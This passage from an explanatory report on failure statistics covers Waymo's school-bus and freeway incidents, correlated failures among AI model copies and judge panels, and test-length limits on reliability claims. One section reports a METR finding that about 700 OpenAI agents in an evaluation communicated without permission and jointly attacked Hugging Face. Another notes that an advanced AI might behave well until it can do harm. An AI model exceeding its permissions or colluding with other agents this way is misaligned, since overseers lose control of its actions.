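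Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that the software and vehicles keep changing, so old miles may describe a system that no longer exists (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown, and that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes in each part to analyse. Both of Waymo's points are fair, but they don't rule out a new fault in a new version, which happened in the autumn of 2025.

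### A software update and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its flashing red lights and extended stop sign signal that children are getting on or off. In August 2025, a month after its fleet passed 100 million miles, Waymo released a software version that sometimes caused its cars to break this rule. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the new version changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars stopped for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing because the software calculated that they were in its way.

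The instruction not to obstruct buses was an old one, but it caused this behaviour only after the update. A record of 100 million miles on earlier versions could not have revealed the problem.

Austin has the best count of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, because its school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), lists 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, the car passed while a child who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo told the district in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Waymo installed the fix gradually between 5 and 17 November, so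 some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have it.

But the cars kept passing school buses after all of them had received the fix. In December Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, and by late January the Austin count was 23, according to Education Week (2026). In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time.

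At least one case had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. An assessor who studied only the driving software might not count this as a failure, but it was a failure of the deployed system, which includes the assistant.

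None of the 23 passings caused a collision, so none appears in Waymo's crash rate. But 23 passings are too few to show that passing a bus is harmless. If each had a 12% chance of hitting someone, all 23 would still avoid a collision about one time in 20.

### Rare encounters in an average

A rate per mile hides such a fault because it combines three quantities:

crashes per mile = g × p × c

Here g is the number of encounters with a situation per mile, p is the chance that the car fails in an encounter, and c is the chance that such a failure leads to a crash. If g is small, the product g × p × c can be very small even when p is high.

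Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week, the distance NHTSA gave for Waymo's fleet in late 2025. For illustration, assume it meets a loading school bus once every 1,000 miles, or 2,000 times a week, and that one illegal passing in 1,000 injures someone. Assume also that its other injury crashes happen at Waymo's published rate of 0.67 per million miles.

| Chance of illegally passing a bus | Illegal passings per week | Injury crashes per million miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
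|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.67 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.68 | 82% |
| 1 in 10 | 200 | 0.77 | 80% |

A fleet that illegally passed one in ten school buses would still look 80% safer than human drivers in crashes per mile. If it passed one in 100, this would add one injury crash a year to about 70 others, an increase too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. But cameras on the buses would make the 20 illegal passings a week obvious. Counting failures per encounter therefore reveals the fault much sooner, without waiting for an injury.

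The arithmetic is the same as for the supplier agent whose errors depended on its mix of requests. The crash rate also leaves out every failure that happens to do no harm.

### How often do the cars fail at a bus?

Calculating a failure rate per encounter requires knowing how many loading school buses Waymo's cars meet, but that number isn't public. The closest public figure is from Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who said in January 2026 that the cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country, as Education Week reports. Assuming 3,000 encounters a week nationally and using Austin's 1.5 violations a week, the rate is one failure in 2,000 encounters.

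But that rate divides one city's failures by the whole country's encounters. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman puts the Austin fleet at about 200 cars, roughly a fifteenth of the total. If Austin's cars had a fifteenth of the encounters, they met about 200 buses a week and failed at about one in 130. The rate would be higher if Peña's total includes buses that were driving along. These estimates differ by a factor of 15. Waymo has cameras on every car, so it could replace them with an actual count.

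Peña also said Waymo was confident that its cars did better around school buses than people do. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of autonomous vehicles for about 30 years, argues that they do worse. Austin had recorded 24 violations by Waymo's 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars. Human drivers had more than 7,000, but because there are so many of them, he estimates their rate at about one per 100. He adds that 98% of the people who received a citation did not receive another that semester, while Waymo's cars kept repeating the offence.

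Koopman's twelvefold gap is in violations per car, though, not per encounter, and a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car. Two million miles a week among 3,067 robotaxis is about 650 miles each. If a private car covers 230 miles a week, the gap per mile is about fourfold.

Education Week cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. Over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, that is 13 times per million miles. If each of the 200 Austin robotaxis drove 650 miles a week, their 1.5 violations a week would come to about 12 per million miles, close to the national rate.

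Waymo's cars in Austin may therefore have been several times worse than local drivers or about as bad as drivers nationally. Neither estimate suggests they were better, let alone by the 82% seen in injury crashes. A company's cars could have a much better crash record than human drivers and still be no better at following a rule that protects children.

### The freeway ban

The same gap between the average and a particular situation led California to restrict Waymo in November 2026. The company had begun carrying passengers on the state's freeways a year earlier. In May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. It recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 such incidents, according to ABC7 News, and began gradually resuming the rides in late July.

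On 5 November three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo seemed to try to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. From 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from operating or testing its driverless cars on freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a spokesman who called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after earlier restrictions and fixes.

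Waymo said the incidents near the Highway 101 site involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also paused freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. It still gives more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

The 82% figure could not have shown how well the cars handle freeway closures, because it covers only surface streets. Waymo says its freeway mileage is still too limited for a comparison. Even a freeway crash rate would have left out cars that entered a closure and hit nothing. The public also does not know how many closures the cars encountered, so it cannot tell whether 13 entries is a terrible record, as it would be over 50 closures, or quite a good one, as it would be over 50,000.

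### Judging each situation or the total harm

The DMV had good reasons to act without knowing the failure rate per closure. Waymo had changed its software after the May incidents, but its cars still entered another closure, so the DMV could not rely on the company's assurance that a fix worked. A single error could kill someone working on foot beside fast traffic. The restriction was also narrow and did not affect service on city streets.

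Koopman's general rule for such cases is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. If it is not, the company should exclude that situation from the conditions in which the car may operate. For school buses, this might mean avoiding known bus stops when buses use them. Under his rule, a good record at intersections cannot make up for a bad one around school buses, just as a driver with no accidents must still pay the fine for passing a bus.

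People who judge by total harm would object that restrictions on driverless cars send passengers back to human drivers, who crash more. By Waymo's figures, every million city-street miles driven by people instead of its cars adds about three injury crashes. These would be ordinary crashes that nobody connects with the restrictions, so a regulator who responds only to visible failures may do more harm than good.

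Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. Over five school days, those hours add up to about a quarter of the week. If 200 cars drive 130,000 miles a week, spread evenly across all hours, a pause would shift about 32,000 of those miles to human drivers. Given the difference between human and Waymo injury crash rates in Austin, that would add about one injury crash every 12 weeks.

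Over the same 12 weeks, the pause would prevent about 18 illegal passings by Waymo's cars. By the number of injury crashes alone, it would be worthwhile only if more than one passing in 18 injured someone. The true risk is probably much lower, so by this measure Waymo was right to keep driving.

But the calculation leaves out important factors. Robotaxis may be busier than average at those hours, which would increase the harm from a pause, while some passengers would take a bus or stay at home, which would reduce it. Hitting a child is also likely to do more harm than the average injury crash.

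Short of a full pause, Waymo could have kept its cars away from the stops where buses were loading. This could have prevented most of the passings while still letting Waymo drive most of its miles. Koopman notes that the Austin district has had an app for tracking its buses since 2016. When a dangerous situation is easy to identify and avoid, the total-harm argument also supports a narrow restriction.

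The argument that Waymo reduces total harm is weaker for freeways, because no published comparison shows that Waymo is safer than human drivers there. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so human drivers leave less room for improvement. Passengers who now take a Waymo on city streets instead of riding on the freeway may even face a higher risk than before, but nobody can tell without a freeway crash rate.

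The rate per mile is the right measure for deciding whether Waymo's service as a whole reduces injuries, and there is strong evidence that it does so on city streets. But to decide whether the cars may drive past a school or through roadworks, a regulator needs the number of times they have encountered each situation and the number of times they failed, instead of the rate per mile. The regulator could require companies to report both numbers.

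### Disengagements

Before driverless cars had enough miles for crash rates, people often compared companies by disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode and a human driver takes over. California requires companies that test with a safety driver to report them. The 479 events from 2017 to 2019 that Pan and colleagues used to contrast counts with rates were disengagements, divided among the four companies as follows:

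| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Miles between disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 12,000 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 8,300 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 4,400 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1,700 |

Waymo had the most disengagements because it drove by far the most miles, about 2.7 million compared with Zoox's 98,000. Zoox had seven times as many disengagements per mile. These data predate Waymo's public driverless service, which began in 2020, and do not show how the companies compare today.

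The researchers also found that Pony AI's disengagement rate fell by about 14% a month and Cruise's by about 7%. Waymo's seemed to fall by 2% a month, but its disengagements were bunched into some months more than chance would explain. Once the researchers allowed for that, they could not distinguish the decline from no change.

Even a correct disengagement rate per mile is a poor measure of danger, because the safety driver often decides when to disengage the system. Suppose two companies test identical cars on identical roads. One tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, which they do every 1,000 miles. The other tells them to wait until a crash seems likely, which leads them to take over every 10,000 miles. The second company reports a rate ten times lower, although its testing is more dangerous. Routes can also distort the comparison, because drivers have fewer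 reasons to take over on quiet roads.

Disengagement counts also omit hazards that nobody reacts to. The Waymos that drove past school buses had no safety driver to take over, and nothing triggers the software to hand over control when it wrongly determines that the car should proceed. A test car could make the same mistake without a disengagement if its safety driver also failed to notice the bus.

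California still collects the figures. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025. A company can use the reports to track its own progress if its routes and instructions to drivers stay much the same. To estimate danger, it would also have to simulate what the car would have done in each takeover if the driver had not stepped in.

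## When failures are not independent or the true rate is unknown

Two systems can face the same situations, have the same average failure rate, and still carry very different risks. Suppose a company wants an agent to take 100,000 actions. System A has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each action. System B has a 1% chance of containing a hidden defect that makes it fail on one action in 1,000 on average, and it never fails if the defect is absent.

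| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in 100,000 actions | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 1% |
| Number of failures, if there are any | usually 1 or 2 | about 100 |

The average is a good guide to the total number of failures across many unrelated systems. An insurer that covers 1,000 products from different developers, each with B's odds, can expect about ten defective products and 1,000 failures. If the insurer instead covers 1,000 customers who all use the same product, the expected total is still 1,000 failures, but there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of about 100,000, which could bankrupt the insurer.

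The company also can't work out from the average how likely the job is to finish without a failure, or how much quick detection would help. If the company switches the agent off at its first failure, A causes 0.63 failures on average and B causes 0.01. If nobody notices failures until the end, both cause one on average, so monitoring prevents far more failures with B.

A trial also affects A and B differently. A has a 95% chance of completing 5,000 trial actions without a failure, and it is just as risky afterwards. If B completes them without a failure, the chance that it has the defect falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 15,000, assuming the trial includes the conditions that trigger the defect.

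### When a monthly risk compounds

David Krueger, an AI researcher, discussed the same distinction in a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people often debate AI risk. He had previously argued that if running an AI system for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years has about a 95% chance:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

He later realised that this works only if each month brings a new, independent chance of disaster. The 5% might instead reflect uncertainty about the system itself, such as a 95% chance that it is completely safe and a 5% chance that it causes a disaster as soon as it runs. In that case, running it for five years, or running many copies, is no riskier than running one copy for a day.

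Krueger thought a figure like 5% usually combines both kinds of uncertainty. The mix has a large effect on long-run risk:

| What the 5% consists of | Risk after 1 month | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new 5% chance each month | 5% | 46% | 95% |
| A 4% chance of a bad system, plus a new 1% chance each month | 5% | 15% | 47% |
| A 5% chance of a bad system | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Krueger described the difference as one between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, like the roll of a die, and epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge that more evidence could reduce. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the property that matters is independence. He imagined a well-intentioned system that goes wrong on a fixed 1% of all possible questions. Nobody knows which questions these are, so the uncertainty is epistemic. But each new question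 has its own 1% chance of being one of them, so the chance of at least one failure reaches 63% after 100 questions. Krueger agreed. Another commenter gave the opposite case, a system that has a random chance of being dangerous, settled once when someone switches it on. That risk does not grow with time or with the number of copies.

An operator should ask whether each additional month, action or copy of the system brings a new chance of failure. Each unusual invoice may bring a new chance that an agent misreads it, but whether the agent's instructions contain a wrong tax rate is already fixed before it processes the first invoice.

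In Krueger's example, a bad system would fail on its first day, so a system that survives the day must be safe. He warned against relying on this reasoning for advanced AI, which might behave well until it had an opportunity to do harm.

Krueger still gave a lot of weight to the possibility that an AI system has a roughly constant chance of becoming dangerous in every second it runs. Shah answered that people should estimate the chance of the system ever becoming dangerous, allowing for how long it will run, because they have much better intuitions about that than about a chance per second. Krueger gave three reasons for keeping the rate:

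- Many systems might become dangerous eventually, but not within any reasonable time.
- People might want to run a potentially dangerous system for a limited period.
- If most of the risk is far off, people can use the time to prepare.

Shah is right about how to make the estimate, because few people could tell whether their belief matches a chance of one in a billion per second, which is about 3% a year, or one in 100 million per second, which is about 27% a year. Krueger is right that a single lifetime figure is not enough to decide how long to run a system. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of becoming dangerous within five years. Stopping it after a month does not reduce that risk if all of it falls in the first week, but cuts it to less than 0.1% if it is spread evenly. An assessor could satisfy both by estimating the total chance for several periods, such as a week, a year and ten years,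 and calculating rates from those.

### Copies that fail together

Engineers often make a system safer by adding a backup. If two pumps each fail on one demand in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one demand in 10,000. Copies of an AI model are much less independent because they have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A request that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others.

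Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the risk can depend on whether safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, which is ten times worse than relying on one safeguard that fails 1% of the time. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI safe and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of the conditions in which they fail.

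Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured joint failure directly. They gave pairs of agents 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code judged whether each agent had followed the rules. In a third of the tasks, both agents used the same small model, Mistral Small, and one failed 39.4% of the time and the other 37.2%.

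| Outcome with two copies of one model | Predicted if independent | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| At least one succeeds | 85.4% | 63.7% |
| Both succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |

If two agents tend to fail on the same tasks, multiplying their separate rates makes a backup look much more reliable than it is, because the backup helps only when the other agent fails alone. It also makes a chain that needs both agents to succeed look less reliable than it is, because overlapping failures ruin fewer tasks in total.

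The second agent failed on 92% of the tasks that the first one failed, compared with 37% of all tasks. If a company uses one copy to review another's work, it could badly underestimate u, the chance that nothing catches an error, by estimating it from the reviewer's overall failure rate. Some of the overlap arose because the first agent handed its work to the second, which may have inherited its mistakes. But in a separate test, copies that worked without seeing each other's output still failed together on more than 80% of the tasks that either failed.

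Using a different model for the second agent helped only a little. When both agents used Mistral Small, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one failed. The share fell to 74% when the second agent used a smaller model from the same company and to 79% when it used a Google model. The 74% is low partly because the smaller model often failed alone. After allowing for that, Bhardwaj and colleagues found no reliable benefit from choosing a different company.

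These agents failed far more often than a company would accept, but the pattern also appeared with a stronger model. When Grok 4.5 did the first part of the work and Mistral Small the second, their failure rates were 1.7% and 5.9%. If those failures were independent, both agents would be expected to fail on about two of the 1,901 tasks, but both failed on 33. Here too, mistakes that Mistral Small inherited from Grok 4.5 may explain some of the joint failures.

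### Panels of different models

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. If two models both answer a question wrong and choose at random among three wrong options, they will agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree much more often than this when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so accurate models may back each other up less reliably than their low error rates suggest.

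Correlated failures limit what voting can achieve. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

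Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel's value in independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × c),

where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/c, or 2.6.

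All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because Kohli chose a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, and some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Still, a company that lets an agent act whenever nine AI reviewers agree should not expect an error rate near zero.

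Knowing how often each pair of models fails together is not enough to predict how often all of them will. In the following example, three models each answer four questions:

| Question | Wrong models, case 1 | Wrong models, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y and Z | none |
| 2 | X | X and Y |
| 3 | Y | X and Z |
| 4 | Z | Y and Z |

In both cases, every model is wrong on two questions, and every pair is wrong together on one. All three models fail together on one of the four questions in case 1 and on none in case 2. Yet a majority vote is right on three questions in case 1 and only one in case 2. Case 2 is better for a company that can recognise a right answer, for example by running a program's tests, but a company that must rely on the vote does better in case 1.

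In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with about 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No method that picks one of the models' answers could therefore have scored above 94.8%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and a few of them might have wrong answer keys, which would make every model appear to fail at once. Chen had to regrade an earlier set of results because the marking program misread long answers.

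The safest approach is to run the agent and its backup on the same tasks and count how often both fail. Without that measurement, an operator can assume only that the rate of joint failure is no higher than the failure rate of the more reliable one. Two agents that each fail 1% of the time might also fail together 1% of the time, which is 100 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their rates. A reviewer that works differently, such as a program that recalculates every total, may be more useful than a second model even if it catches fewer errors overall.

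Larger groups of agents need more detailed records. In a test with four copies of Mistral Small, all four succeeded on 53% of 717 tasks. Using only the success rates of single agents and pairs, Bhardwaj and colleagues could guarantee, with 95% confidence, a joint success rate of at least 25%. Including the rates for groups of three raised the guarantee to 41%.

### A shared cause outside the model

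Copies can also fail together because they depend on the same service. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025). But Smart Cities Dive reports that so many cars asked for confirmation that Waymo could not keep up, and cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo then told the fleet to pull over and later updated the software so that cars would cross junctions with dark signals more decisively.

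A test of one car at one dark traffic signal would probably have gone well, because a remote worker would have answered promptly. Suppose 20 workers can each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. They can handle 100 requests an hour. If a blackout produces 2,000 an hour, the queue grows by 800 every hour, and most cars wait even though neither the cars nor the workers have become less reliable.

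The harm from stopped cars can also rise faster than their number. One stopped car is a nuisance, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds stopping during an earthquake, flood or fire. The same number of stops spread over a year would do much less harm.

### One failure or 700?

When failures share a cause, an assessor has to decide how many to count. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the evaluation involved tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated with each other without permission, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

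If there were 30,000 agents and each of the 700 that took part counts as a failure, the failure rate was 2.3% per agent. Treating those failures as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2% to 2.5%, which is far too narrow because the agents influenced one another. The next evaluation might produce no such failures or several thousand. The evaluation provides only one incident for predicting how often attacks like this begin.

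The larger number is useful for other purposes. Each of the 700 agents could have declined to take part, so a developer trying to correct the behaviour has 700 cases to explain. About 58% of the agents that communicated joined the attack, which gives a first indication of how far such an incident can spread.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) uses a definition in which an AI incident can be "an event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to harm, so several related failures can count as one incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposes that the AI Incident Database, which is a public database of reports, record substantially similar incidents as "variants" instead of investigating each one in full. This limits the editors' work and suits a collection of cases, but anyone who calculates a failure rate from the number of entries will miss most of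 the failures.

A report is more useful if it gives both the number of incidents and the number of failures in each. Suppose two companies each have 100 failures a year. One has 100 separate incidents, and the other has two incidents with 50 failures each. The first should try to make its agents more accurate in general, while the second would gain more from a way to stop all its agents quickly.

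### Clustered counts

If failures are independent and occur at a steady rate, the number of failures each month follows a Poisson distribution. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, equals its mean. Counts are overdispersed if their variance is larger than their mean.

Suppose a fleet averages ten failures a month. If the failures are independent, about 96% of months will have between 4 and 16. If they come in groups of ten, with one group a month on average, the variance is ten times the mean. In that case, 37% of months will have no failures and 26% will have at least 20, so a manager who plans for 16 would be overwhelmed in about one month in four.

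Overdispersion also makes trends less certain. For the driverless-car disengagements described earlier, Pan and colleagues divided the variance by the variance expected if disengagements were independent. The ratio was close to one for Cruise and Zoox, 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. Waymo's 224 disengagements therefore carried about as much information as 110 independent ones, and Pony AI's 43 about as much as 14. Allowing for the clustering widened the margin of error on Waymo's trend by about 40%. The ratio does not show what caused the clustering, which could come from changes in routes or in the fleet.

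A steady record from one system does not rule out a shared defect. If system B has the defect, it fails about once in every 1,000 actions, and its monthly failure counts look as regular as those of any process with independent failures. But across the possible cases, with and without the defect, the variance in the number of failures per 100,000 actions is 100 times the mean. An assessor can learn about this kind of variation only by comparing different systems or versions.

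### Updates and new defects

The failure rate can also change with time since release. One commenter on Krueger's post, who works in software operations, wrote that most of the risk comes when someone first turns on new hardware or deploys new code. If the hazard rate is high just after release, the overall failure rate depends on how often the system is updated.

Suppose each new version of an agent causes ten failures in its first week and one in each later week. Its MTBF is 17 hours in the first week and 168 hours after that.

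| Release schedule | Failures per year |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 61 |
| Every four weeks | 169 |
| Every week | 520 |

Updates can also remove faults, so the slowest release schedule is not necessarily the best. In this example, each release adds nine failures in its first week. If a release also halves the later rate, to one failure every two weeks, the reduction offsets those nine failures after another 18 weeks. A developer who releases a new version every month would not reach that point unless later versions kept the lower rate.

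Pan and colleagues recommend retesting whatever an update affects, and they would do the same for each change a self-improving system makes to itself. Some of the old evidence may still be useful after a small change, but the effects of the change can be hard to predict, as with the update that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses.

Updates also affect Krueger's argument. A 5% chance that an unchanging system has a hidden defect does not compound over time. But if the developer replaces the system every month, and each version has an independent 5% chance of a serious new defect, the chance of at least one defective version in five years is 95%. Krueger's original calculation is then correct, with versions in place of months.

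Because copies share defects, a developer can learn about a whole fleet by updating a small part of it. Suppose system B runs as 1,000 copies that each take 100 actions an hour. If it has the defect, releasing it to every copy at once causes about 500 failures in five hours. Releasing it to only ten copies causes about five failures in the same time, with a 99.3% chance of at least one, which would alert the developer. But the trial has to include the conditions that cause the failures. A trial during the school holidays would not show how a car behaves at a loading school bus, and ten cars in a blackout would not send enough requests to overwhelm the remote staff.

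## How much evidence a low failure rate needs

A trial that includes all the right conditions can still be too short. An agent that fails once in 500 actions has a 14% chance of completing 1,000 actions without a failure, so a developer who sees that result cannot conclude that the agent's failure rate is much lower than 1 in 500. Demonstrating a lower failure rate requires a longer test, and for the lowest rates the test would take longer than any project lasts.

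### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs n independent actions, drawn from real conditions of use, and none of them fails. The chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 clean actions, the bound is 3 in 1,000. If the true p were any higher, the chance of a clean test would have been less than 5%. The probability that p is below the bound also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%.

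Each failure in the test raises the bound, so the tester needs more actions to support the same claim:

| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound on p | Actions needed to show that p is below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,800 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17,000 |

In Zhao's example of billing disputes, the company accepts the service only if the bound on its failure rate is below 2.5%. A run of 119 conversations without a serious failure would be enough, but a service with a true failure rate of 1.8% has only about a 12% chance of such a run. To show that this service meets the limit, the company would need about 1,400 conversations, with around 25 serious failures among them. A system whose failure rate is only slightly below the limit therefore needs more than ten times as much testing as one that hardly ever fails.

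The tester also has to fix the length of the test in advance. If p is exactly at the limit, each test has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. A developer who starts again after every failed test has a 51% chance of a clean run within 14 attempts, and reporting only that run would be misleading.

### A billion hours

The same reasoning applies to time. If a system runs for T hours without a failure, setting exp(−λT) to 0.05 gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/T per hour.

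Civil aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours (10^-9 per hour). Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of operation without a catastrophic failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy of a system. Running 1,000 copies at once would shorten this to 342 years. From calculations of this kind, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing cannot establish such low failure rates for software.

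The two NASA researchers also rejected two possible shortcuts. One is a reliability growth model, which fits a trend to the times between failures as developers fix bugs and extrapolates it. They found that these models still need far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program that check each other. If two versions failed independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Testing each version would take only 300,000 hours. But the calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and directly measuring how often both versions fail together would again take billions of hours.

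Less demanding targets are much more practical to test. To support a claim that a shutdown system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, engineers need 3,000 demands without a failure, which they can often simulate. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should still measure reliability where they can, because those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. These views are compatible because testing can support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, even though it can't support a claim of one in a billion hours.

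### Even odds of another clean period

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record predicts. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every value of λ as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the plausibility of each value is proportional to exp(−λt), the chance that a system with that rate would have survived so long. Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over all these values gives

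t/(t + s).

If the period ahead is as long as the failure-free record, the chance of getting through it without a failure is one half. A system that has run for a year without a failure therefore has only even odds of getting through a second year without one. For a 99% chance, the failure-free record has to be 99 times as long as the period ahead.

The even odds are an average over all plausible failure rates. If the true rate is 3/t, the upper bound from the rule of three, the chance of another period of length t without a failure is only 5%.

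The result assumes that the failure rate is constant, that future conditions match past ones, and that the assessor has no other evidence. Other evidence can change the odds a lot, as with system B, where a short record without failures was convincing because only a rare hidden defect could cause failures. But then most of the confidence comes from the earlier evidence, which also needs justification.

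### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, applied the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher, a company would need

3/(1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If the company also wanted to show that its cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test would succeed, it would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so matching the human injury rate would take only 3.9 million clean miles.

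Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. But that calculation assumes no deaths, and at least two people died in crashes involving driverless Waymos in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit him.

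At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance. With two deaths, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, twice the human rate. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to show that it matches human drivers on deaths, though its record over this distance doesn't suggest that it is worse. Waymo advises against comparisons with national averages because crash risk varies so much from place to place.

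Leaving out both deaths on the grounds that other drivers caused the crashes would lower the bound to 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. The human rate would then also have to leave out crashes that someone else caused. If those are half of the total, the target halves and the required distance doubles to 550 million miles.

A large difference takes less driving to prove than a small one. If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the human rate, about 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of showing that its cars are safer than human drivers. That is roughly twice what its cars have driven so far. Proving a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles.

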